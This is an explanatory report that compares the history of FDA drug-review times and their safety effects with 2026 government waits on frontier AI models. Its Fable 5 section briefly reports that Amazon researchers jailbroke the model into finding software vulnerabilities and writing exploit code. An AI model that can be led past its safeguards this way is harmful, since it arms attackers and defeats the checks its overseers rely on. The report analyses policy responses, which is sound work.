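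Light's criticisms of the original count are stronger. Grabowski and Wang left out first-in-class drugs and drugs for rare diseases that were not yet available in America, but included American ones that were not available in Europe. Light also pointed out that a drug sold in many countries may be a commercial success without being much better than existing treatments. In the assessments he cites, only 11 to 15 percent of new drugs offered patients a substantial improvement.

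Whichever measure of productivity is better, the location of drug research changed. The American share of research spending fell from about two thirds in the early 1960s to one third by 1980, was still about a third in 1990, and rose to nearly half by 2000.

### Prices, public research and biotechnology

Faster reviews may have helped bring research back to America, but several other things changed. Grabowski and Wang note that the American drug market grew much faster than the European and Japanese markets during the 1990s. American buyers paid high prices for new drugs, while most European governments controlled what companies could charge.

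Every company that sold drugs in America, whether Swiss or American, faced slow approvals and could charge high prices there. The high prices helped American companies more only because those companies made a larger share of their sales at home. Prices therefore better explain why companies launched drugs in America first than why American companies invented more drugs.

Public research was more likely to give companies in America an advantage, because they were close to the scientists doing it. In 1972 the American government spent $2.2 billion on health research, according to the National Academies, while the British government spent $200 million and the West German government $168 million. The National Academies' *Rising to the Challenge* (2012) attributes American leadership in the industry to enormous federal investments. But the government was already spending this much while the American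 share of drug research was falling, so public money alone cannot explain the later recovery. It probably helped much more once companies could turn university biology into products.

That happened with biotechnology, which makes drugs such as proteins by modifying the genes of living cells. Biotechnology drugs rose from 4 percent of the world's new drugs in 1982–92 to 16 percent in 1993–2003, and American companies introduced about half of them. American companies introduced 32 more new drugs in the second period than in the first, and biotechnology accounted for 28 of the increase. European companies introduced 17 more biotechnology drugs but 64 fewer of other kinds. The American industry therefore gained share partly because it was strong in a new field and partly because European and Japanese companies introduced fewer conventional drugs.

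*Going, Going, Gone?* (2021), a report from the American think tank ITIF, attributes Europe's decline to strict biotechnology rules, price controls and limits on mergers. If the biotechnology rules did drive research away, Europe would be an example of regulation harming a home industry. But the FDA's review is a different kind of regulation, because every company must pass it to sell drugs in America, wherever it does its research. European companies could avoid Europe's biotechnology rules by moving their laboratories to America.

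More recent evidence also points to continued American leadership, though China is catching up in research. *States, global power and access to medicines* cites an analysis showing that the United States still dominated the main patents behind drugs the FDA approved between 1996 and 2010. In 2019 no company based in China held the patent on any of the world's ten best-selling drugs, although Chinese patents and scientific publications had surged. ITIF (2024) warns that America could lose its lead to China, mainly because of price controls and weaker patent protection.

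## What shortened American reviews, and what happened to safety

American drug reviews became much faster between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. Some reforms helped the FDA review the same evidence faster, for instance by adding reviewers or making applications better organised. Others let it approve drugs on less evidence, which by design gives up some protection. Deadlines reduce safety only if they push reviewers into hasty decisions.

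### Priority review and new application rules

The FDA made faster reviews a goal in October 1978. After a critical GAO report in 1980, the FDA promised to cut processing time within three years by 25 percent for important drugs and 15 percent for others. Its main change was priority review, under which staff were to review important drugs first. It also began meeting with companies before their largest trials to agree on what those trials had to show.

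*Food and Drug Administration's Efforts to Speed Up the Drug Review Process* (Densmore, 1981), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, compared applications from before and after these changes.

| Applications received in fiscal years | Important drugs approved | Average months | Other drugs approved | Average months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–77 | 12 | 15.5 | 48 | 12.1 |
| 1979–80 | 14 | 8.9 | 85 | 11.4 |

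These averages are too low because the GAO stopped counting six months after each period ended and so missed the slowest approvals. This affected both periods, and the FDA had approved 34 percent of the important applications each time, so the improvement for important drugs is probably real, although it is based on only 26 drugs.

Most of the FDA's improvement came from one of its six reviewing divisions, the one for metabolic and hormonal drugs, which cut its average review time from 12.1 months to 5.7. The other five divisions combined averaged 11.6 months in both periods, and one of them, the heart and kidney division, slowed from 10.4 months to 16.2.

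The results were uneven partly because the FDA had never put its priority policy in writing. Of the 41 reviewers the auditors interviewed, 14 did not know they were supposed to review important drugs first. Delays also remained in FDA laboratories, which had 45 days to check a company's methods for testing its drug's quality but took 182 days on average for 14 important drugs. GAO's *Speeding Up the Drug Review Process* (1981) recommended written rules for priority review, and the auditors later recorded that the FDA had adopted them.

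GAO's *Progress and Problems in FDA's Drug Approval Process* (1981) had also suggested longer patents to encourage research. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 restored lost patent time, which reduced what a slow review cost a company, but patients waited just as long.

In 1985 the FDA finished rewriting its rules for drug applications, seven years after announcing that it would. Under the plans Densmore described, companies would divide an application into sections for the different groups of reviewers. Until then, studies of how the body absorbs a drug had been scattered through the file, and the specialists who reviewed them received their first request an average of 133 days after the application for an important drug arrived. Companies would also no longer have to send a detailed report on every patient. The FDA expected its new rules for trials and applications to cut several months to a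 year or more from the typical seven years between a drug's first human test and its approval. The 1985 rules also allowed the FDA to approve a drug based on foreign trials alone if they met American standards, which answered one of Wardell's main complaints.

None of this kept reviews short. Applications submitted in 1975 took an average of 20 months to approve, and those submitted in 1987 took 33 months, according to GAO's *FDA Review Times* (1996). GAO followed the 1987 applications for longer, so their average includes more very slow approvals, but this probably doesn't explain the whole increase. In *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (2024), Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers blame a shortage of federal money for a backlog in the late 1980s. The FDA had too few people to keep up with the applications, even when they were better organised.

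### AIDS and approval on less evidence

In 1987 the FDA approved AZT, the first drug for AIDS, less than four months after its maker applied. Many patients expected to die before the next drug finished years of trials, so they campaigned for access to drugs that companies were still testing. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP held a large protest at the FDA's headquarters. Later that month the agency issued new rules for drugs against life-threatening and severely debilitating illnesses. It could not have written them in a few days, so the protest was at most the last step in a longer campaign.

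The 1988 rules let companies consult the FDA early about trial design and let large numbers of patients take a promising drug while testing continued. The FDA also accepted that people with serious illnesses were willing to take greater risks, and it could ask for further trials after approval.

A second set of rules, in December 1992, created accelerated approval. It allows the FDA to approve a drug for its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Examples are the immune cell count of someone with HIV and the size of a tumour. A trial that measures survival may take years, while one that counts cells may take months. Accelerated approval therefore shortens development time, which faster review of applications cannot. The company must confirm the benefit in later trials.

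The risk is that a drug improves the measurement without helping the patient. The FDA acknowledges, in a passage that Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues quote, that using a surrogate "almost always introduces some uncertainty" into weighing a drug's risks and benefits. For someone with AIDS in 1988, that uncertainty was worth accepting. A person likely to die within two years, with no other treatment, loses little if the drug fails and may die waiting for it. The uncertainty is harder to justify for a patient who has a milder illness or already has a drug that works.

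Congress nevertheless extended faster routes to many more drugs. A 1997 law created a "fast track" for serious conditions, and a 2012 law added a "breakthrough" designation. The 2012 law also dropped the requirement that a drug seeking accelerated approval offer a meaningful benefit over existing treatments. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that 49 percent of new drugs approved between 1980 and 1992 had a special designation or used a faster route, compared with 74 percent after the 2012 law. Many of those drugs got only a quicker review or more advice from the FDA, so the increase does not mean that three quarters of new drugs are now approved on weaker evidence. Accelerated approval accounts for 11 percent of the drugs approved since 1992.

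A less visible change may matter more. The FDA had normally expected two well-controlled trials, but since 1997 it has been able to accept one, along with other confirming evidence. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in any single trial, its chance of passing two independent trials is 1 in 1,600. Dropping the second trial saves time and money, but the protection lost depends on how good the confirming evidence is. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues note that neither the law nor the FDA's regulations define confirming evidence.

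### User fees and deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to review important drugs within six months and others within 12, later reduced to 10. The target was to meet these deadlines for 90 percent of applications, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA can meet a deadline by approving a drug, refusing it, or listing problems for the company to fix. The fees expire unless Congress renews them, as it has done six times, so the FDA has good reason to meet its targets.

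Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues calculated the median time from first application to approval for the 1,355 new drugs the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022.

| Period of approval | All new drugs (months) | Priority drugs | Standard drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to the 1992 law | 26.6 | 21.6 | 33.5 |
| 1992–97 | 18.5 | 12.1 | 22.9 |
| 1997–2002 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| 2002–07 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| 2007–12 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
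| 2012–17 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 2017–22 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

Most of the improvement came within ten years of the 1992 law. The overall median review time fell again after 2017 because more drugs were getting priority, although neither priority nor standard reviews became faster.

Reviews were already getting faster when the fees began, so the fees probably don't explain the whole fall from 26.6 months to about 10. Among the 905 applications covered by the GAO's 1996 testimony, the average time to approval dropped from 33 months for those submitted in 1987 to 19 months for those submitted in 1992. These averages somewhat exaggerate the improvement because the GAO stopped counting in May 1995, when the 1992 applications were at most three and a half years old. Any that took longer to approve were left out of the average, and the slowest approval in the study took eight years. The share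 of applications approved within two years does not have this problem, and it rose from 23 to 39 percent.

The FDA did not achieve this by approving a larger share of applications. By 1995, it had approved 56 percent of the applications from 1987 and 52 percent of those from 1992. The auditors also applied the user-fee deadlines to decisions on applications from 1987 to 1993, and found that the FDA would have met them about two thirds of the time, with no upward trend. They did not try to explain the improvement, but they found that both the FDA and the companies were taking less time.

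Increased staffing is the most likely reason reviews became shorter. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. The amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than whether companies or taxpayers provided it. HealthDay, reporting on the study, adds that the FDA's staff had been growing for about five years before the fees began. That growth started at about the time reviews began to speed up.

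Mary Olson, an economist who studies the FDA, gives the fees more credit, attributing a 50 percent increase in the speed of review to them. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, also concluded that approval times fell further than the earlier trend would have predicted. These findings are compatible with Carpenter's, since the fees paid for the staff. The disagreement is about what Congress would have done without the fees. It could have hired the same reviewers with tax money, and it had begun to do so in about 1987. But it had let a backlog build up a few years earlier, so there is little reason to think it would have kept hiring for another decade.

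An obvious drawback of fees is that the regulator depends on the companies it regulates. POGO, a watchdog group, quotes Michael Carome of the consumer organisation Public Citizen, who thinks the fees have tilted the FDA towards protecting the industry. David Kessler, the commissioner who helped to introduce them, told the group that they had made the agency stronger on balance, but he warned of "subtle biases". Carpenter's staffing study is evidence that the FDA did not speed up reviews as a favour to the companies that paid, but it does not address whether reviewers became readier to approve drugs.

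### From lag to lead

The gap with Britain closed before American reviews became fast. In the GAO's comparison from the 1970s, reviews averaged 23 months at the FDA and five months in Britain. The 1996 testimony cites a study of 11 drugs that both countries approved between 1986 and 1992. The median review time for those drugs was about 23 months in America and 20 in Britain. The two comparisons cover different drugs, but they suggest that the gap closed mainly because British reviews became about four times as long.

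The FDA then became faster than its British counterpart. In the year to September 1994, Britain licensed 32 new drugs after an average of 24 months. The FDA approved 22 in 1994 after an average of 20 months. The GAO suggested that many people still believed Britain was far quicker because its agency reported assessing a new drug in 56 working days. That figure covered only the first of several stages. An expert committee then examined the application, and in the late 1980s the committee responded to 99 percent of applications with a rejection or a request for changes or more information.

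Most later comparisons are with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews drugs for the European Union and opened in 1995. BioCentury's *Study shows FDA faster at reviews than EMA, Health Canada* reports the findings of Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues at Yale for 2001 to 2010. The median review took 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the EMA and 393 in Canada. Of the drugs approved in both America and Europe, 64 percent were approved in America first. Ross said the findings contradicted claims that slow reviews put American companies and patients at a disadvantage, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Reviews New Drug Applications Faster than European, Canadian Regulators* (2012).

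Gaffney (2012), in *Researchers*, reported critics' objection that the study used the FDA's own review clock instead of the full time a product takes to get approved. The 322 days include repeated rounds of review, which partly answers the objection. America also came out ahead in newer studies. The Yale group found that the FDA was three to four months faster in 2011 to 2015, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA approves drugs three to four months faster than the EMA*, and *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* found a modest European delay for 2013 to 2023.

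For cancer drugs from 2010 to 2019, nearly all of Europe's lag came from longer reviews. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* found that companies applied to the FDA a median of 20 days earlier than in Europe, and that the median review took 200 days in America and 426 in Europe.

A country can have a drug lag of six months even if its reviewers work almost as fast as the FDA's. *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* reports that median approval in 2019 to 2021 took 244 days at the FDA and 428 at the EMA, but the agencies' own scientific assessment took 184 and 218. Much of the remaining difference was time that companies spent answering questions, plus about two months in which the European Commission turned the EMA's opinion into a legal authorisation.

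When a drug went on sale in America first, Americans were also the first to suffer any harm that the trials had missed. They no longer got an early warning from patients abroad, as they had with thalidomide.

### Approvals just before the deadline

If deadlines make reviewers hurry, drugs approved at the last moment should have more safety problems than others. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, tested this with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in 2008. The FDA found errors in their data, and Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives Carpenter's corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved just before a deadline, 15 percent later left the market or received the FDA's most severe warning, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs.

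In a longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems. They suggest that deadlines rush the end of a review, when the FDA and the company settle the label and decide how to manage known risks. If so, the FDA may be approving drugs that are safe when properly used, but with flawed instructions. A doctor who gets no warning about a dangerous dose or combination can harm a patient with such a drug.

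However, the drugs approved just before the deadline may have been different to begin with. The FDA can finish an easy review early, but a drug with worrying trial results is likely to take all the time available and to cause more safety problems after approval, however carefully the FDA reviews it. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli repeated the analysis with a corrected data set and allowed for other differences between the drugs. They found that the link between deadlines and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

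Both sides rely on very few cases. Carpenter's corrected percentages amount to about 13 problem drugs among the deadline approvals and 11 among the rest, so reclassifying a few could change the result. For the same reason, the lack of a significant effect in the reanalysis is weak evidence that deadlines do no harm.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids some of these difficulties by looking at when drugs are approved. Regulators approve unusually many drugs just before holidays and at the end of a month or year, although no rule requires this. December accounts for 15 percent of American approvals, almost twice what it would if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia.

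Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. They were no more novel than other drugs, and companies did not appear to time their applications for a December decision. Since a holiday has nothing to do with how dangerous a drug is, this study gives better evidence than the deadline studies do that haste itself lowers the quality of a review. The evidence is still imperfect, because the number of reports depends partly on how many people take a drug, and the study controls for this only in its American data.

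Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many people benefited from getting the same drugs sooner, so they do not know whether the rush does harm on balance. But even if the FDA is too cautious overall, there is no good reason to relax its standards only in December. They propose spreading approvals more evenly, or reviewing some of the drugs headed for approval in busy periods a second time before the final decision. Either would add far less delay than going back to two-year reviews.

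### Whether faster review did more good than harm

Withdrawals are the most common measure of the FDA's mistakes. The GAO reported that they increased after the fees began, and the FDA replied that the increase was not "real", according to Pink Sheet's *Rx Approval Times Depend On Amount, Not Source, Of FDA Funds* (2003). Berndt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the share of drugs that companies withdrew for safety reasons before and after 1992.

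That is evidence against a large increase but not against a moderate one. Suppose the FDA approves 300 drugs in each of two periods, and the share withdrawn rises from 3 percent to 4.5 percent. Companies would withdraw about 14 drugs instead of nine, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. Withdrawal counts also leave out drugs that stay on sale with a new warning. Olson instead used reports of adverse reactions, which are far more numerous, and found that drugs with faster reviews had more serious reactions. These reports are also a rough measure, because doctors are more likely to report a reaction to a drug that is new or in the news.

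In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that the fees and deadlines were worth $11 billion to $13 billion to drug companies, which could sell their products sooner. Their estimate of the gain to patients depended on how much of each drug's value companies could capture through high prices. They concluded that the health benefit of earlier access exceeded even a deliberately high estimate of the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew.

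Their method improves on the older estimates of lives lost because it uses drugs that patients actually took and counts harm as well as benefit. But it infers a drug's value from what people pay for it, so it is open to the same objection as Peltzman's. The only harm it counts is from drugs that were withdrawn. The conclusion is probably right for the 1990s, when the FDA cut about a year from the wait for important drugs. It gives less support to further cuts from today's eight months, because there is less time left to save.

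### Vioxx

The best-known drug disaster of the user-fee period involved Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck designed to be easier on the stomach than older arthritis drugs. The FDA gave it priority review and approved it in May 1999, after about six months.

In 2000 Merck completed a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients. Those on Vioxx had fewer stomach problems but at least four times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart rather than that Vioxx had damaged it. The FDA added information about the risk to the label in 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found that patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo. The difference appeared only after 18 months of use. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that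 Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

More careful reading of the application would probably not have prevented the harm from Vioxx, which critics of fast approval often cite. The trials before approval were mostly too short to detect a risk that took 18 months to appear. A slow review might have helped by accident, as it did with thalidomide. If the FDA had taken two years, as it often did in the 1980s, it would have had the results of the naproxen trial before it decided. It might still have approved Vioxx, since it left the drug on the market for four years after those results came out.

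Longer trials before approval would have been a more reliable safeguard, but they would have delayed every similar drug, including the safe ones. The alternative was to approve Vioxx and immediately start a large heart-safety trial. Merck's evidence on heart risk came from trials it ran for other purposes, one measuring stomach damage and the other testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel.

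### What monitoring after sale can replace

No trial before approval can find every rare harm. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including a single case. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will be injured. Reports from doctors can then reveal the problem quickly, if the injury is unusual enough for them to suspect the drug. Monitoring after approval can therefore find harms that longer testing could find only at enormous expense.

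Reports are much less useful when a drug raises the risk of an illness that is already common. Suppose one in 100 arthritis patients has a heart attack each year and a painkiller doubles that risk. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug will see, on average, one heart attack a year instead of one every two years, and will have no reason to blame the painkiller. To find such an effect, researchers need to compare patients on the drug with similar people who do not take it, preferably in a randomised trial.

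Monitoring is weakest at showing whether a drug works. Patients often get better anyway, and once a drug is on sale, many will not join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. The company, already selling the drug, also has less reason to finish trials quickly. According to *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, accepting less evidence before approval usually postpones the missing work to later studies, which have not consistently informed treatment as quickly as intended. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues also report significant delays in the trials meant to confirm accelerated approvals.

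Someone must also act on the findings. After Vioxx, Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which let the agency order companies to carry out safety studies and change their labels, and required more active surveillance. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, examined whether the FDA then took its first safety action on a new drug any sooner. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that, across the 560 drugs studied, the first action came no sooner overall, although some types of action came earlier. The result is hard to interpret because better surveillance should bring the first action forward, but better labels at approval would push it back, and the two effects could cancel out.

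Approving a drug early and monitoring it afterwards therefore works best when harm is rare, easy to recognise and reversible for most patients, and when the regulator can restrict the drug quickly. It is a poor substitute for trials when the main doubt is whether the drug works, or when harm would appear only after many people had taken it.

### Faster targets and fewer staff

In June 2025 the FDA announced a new voucher for drugs that serve national priorities, and aimed to decide on them within one to two months. According to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, the agency had cut about 3,500 jobs that April, more than one in six. The office that answered safety questions from doctors and the public lost between 75 and 90 percent of its staff. The article warns of slower reviews and delays in detecting harmful side effects.

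The 1990s reforms combined deadlines with hiring. Shorter deadlines with fewer staff leave each reviewer less time per application, and evidence from holiday rushes suggests that this makes mistakes more likely. Carpenter's figure of 3.3 months per 100 staff cannot predict the effect of the 2025 cuts, because many of those who left did not review drugs. But losing safety staff weakens the monitoring that a one-month review would depend on most.

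## How long AI models have been held back for review

The drug-lag debate was about reviews that took from a few months to eight years. In 2026, officials and companies proposed or imposed waits on AI models, mostly of two weeks to three months. Most delayed a model's release, but one took away a model that people were already using, and another would delay using a model to build its successor.

### The order Trump postponed

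In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives about it, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The White House then drafted an executive order that would let developers give the government access to such models for up to 90 days before release. Officials and selected partners could use that time to find and patch vulnerable software.

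Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to endanger that lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that he had spoken since the previous evening with David Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk. Competition with China may not have been the deciding reason, since one of Axios' sources said simply that Trump "just hates regulation".

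Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, defended the draft as about the mildest step a government could take. But they accepted that a 90-day delay would put a company that took part at a real disadvantage, because it would release its model later than one that did not. They also doubted that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing office, had the resources to review every model in time. They cited the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who had noted that companies had recently released six models in three months.

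At that rate, if every model stayed in review for the full 90 days, the government would have about six to test at any one time. A 30-day limit would reduce that to two, but two new models would still arrive each month. The total work would be the same, and evaluators would have to finish each model three times as fast.

### What the 30 days cover

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, compares the two texts and finds two notable differences. The signed order cut the draft's 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and it gave the Commerce Secretary a role in the consultations. The clause disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" was already in the draft, so it was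 not a late concession to critics.

The order applies only to a "covered frontier model". Under the White House's published text, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous only because it could, for instance, help someone design a pathogen would not qualify.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that the developer and the government choose together for early access, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release typically follows this partner phase, so the public may wait longer than the month that O'Brien, like many reporters, described. The order sets no length for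 the partner phase, but if it lasted two weeks, the public could get the model as much as 44 days after the government did.

Developers don't have to do any of this. Hayes and colleagues, who are lawyers, found that developers face no penalty for staying out and that the government has no power to delay or block a release. They also expect the wait to have little effect on competition between most businesses that use AI, since most would get the new model at the same time. A business could suffer if a rival were a trusted partner, or if the business itself needed the new model to fix a flaw in the old one.

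De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, complains that the government has not defined when the time limit starts, on what grounds officials can extend it, or what happens when it expires. De Mooy wants developers to be free to release a model at that point unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop them. The 1938 drug law had a similar default, which the 1962 amendments removed. Unlike a drug company after 1962, an AI developer can legally release a model without waiting for the government's answer.

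### GPT-5.6

In late June, before the government had finished designing the framework, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

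OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at 20. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the public launch came on 9 July, which was 13 days after the preview began.

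Those 13 days are only a rough measure of the delay the government caused. OpenAI had shown officials the model before 26 June, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. If OpenAI was ready to launch before then, the delay was longer. It could also have been shorter, because OpenAI used the preview to continue testing and might have chosen a gradual release anyway, as Anthropic had with Mythos.

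OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributed the limited preview to the government's request, which suggests that the government was the main cause of the delay. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. About two weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay for the public, though the 20 partners could use the model in the meantime.

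### The Fable 5 shutdown

The government had already taken a much harsher step against Anthropic. On 9 June the company released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed an export licence to provide either version to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

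The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to Bessent, and that Lutnick's letter came about a day after the discovery.

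The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July. Accounts therefore give the length of the shutdown as either 18 or 19 days. A group of American organisations got Mythos 5 back earlier, after the government approved this on 26 June.

The letter restricted a model that was already on the market, so the 18 days were not a test before release. The closest equivalent in medicine is a drug withdrawal, and counting the 18 days as review time would be like counting Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx as part of the drug lag.

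Fable 5 was tested before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of work in which the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. The US government still restricted the model three days after launch. More testing might have found Amazon's technique first, but Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model resist every jailbreak.

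It is unclear whether the shutdown made anyone safer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the code for the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and Rasser warns against assuming its claims are correct. But if Anthropic is right, anyone who wanted this help could have got it elsewhere during the 18 days.

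The episode led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company could presumably have done this without taking the model away from everyone, if the government had allowed it.

The letter also affected work inside Anthropic. A company can usually keep using a model for its own research while the model awaits release. But the licence requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it cut some staff off from the company's best models.

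Rasser considers the legal basis shaky. The government cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published the text by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing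 system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, or whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments.

A company that ignored the June order would break no law, whereas an ordinary licensing system makes it illegal to release a product without approval. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the limits on GPT-5.6 as voluntary.

In practice, the GPT-5.6 launch looked a lot like licensing. Officials decided which customers could have the model, and OpenAI held back the public version at their request. Any developer thinking of refusing also knew what had happened to Fable 5 two weeks earlier. De Mooy suspects that companies complied because resisting would have been worse for them. Hayes and colleagues add that the government is a major customer, which gives it influence even without legal penalties.

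The critics' charge is therefore plausible, but the best evidence for it comes from June, before the framework existed. The finished framework may have made the process more predictable or made the informal pressure permanent, and outsiders cannot tell which without reading it. A clearer test would be whether the government punishes a developer that releases a covered model without taking part.

The secrecy also makes the delay hard to measure. In the 1970s the GAO could calculate how long drug reviews took because it had access to the FDA's files. De Mooy writes that within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told its testing office to stop publishing assessments of models. De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These figures would show whether reviews usually take five days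 or 30, without revealing the classified tests.

### Amodei's proposed wait

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a delay for a different purpose. AI companies use their models to help develop the next ones. If each model speeds up work on its successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, progress could become too fast for people to control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

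Amodei suggested that developers should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Amodei said this wait could get longer over time, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

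The 90-day wait in the May draft and the 90-day maximum in Amodei's rule would delay different things. Under the draft, a developer could have used a finished model to build the next one while outsiders waited for access. Amodei's rule would restrict that internal use, whether or not customers already had the model. But the developer could continue research with human staff and older models, so a 90-day wait would not necessarily delay the next model by 90 days.

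Anthropic also slowed its own work in other ways, though no law required it to. It postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial". The company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

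### Testing that developers already do

Developers test their models whether or not a government asks them to, so a government review may delay a release by less than the review's full length. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and its safeguards. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work across many kinds of request. That much computing would take about 29 days on 1,000 chips or three days on 10,000, so the figure doesn't show how long the search took.

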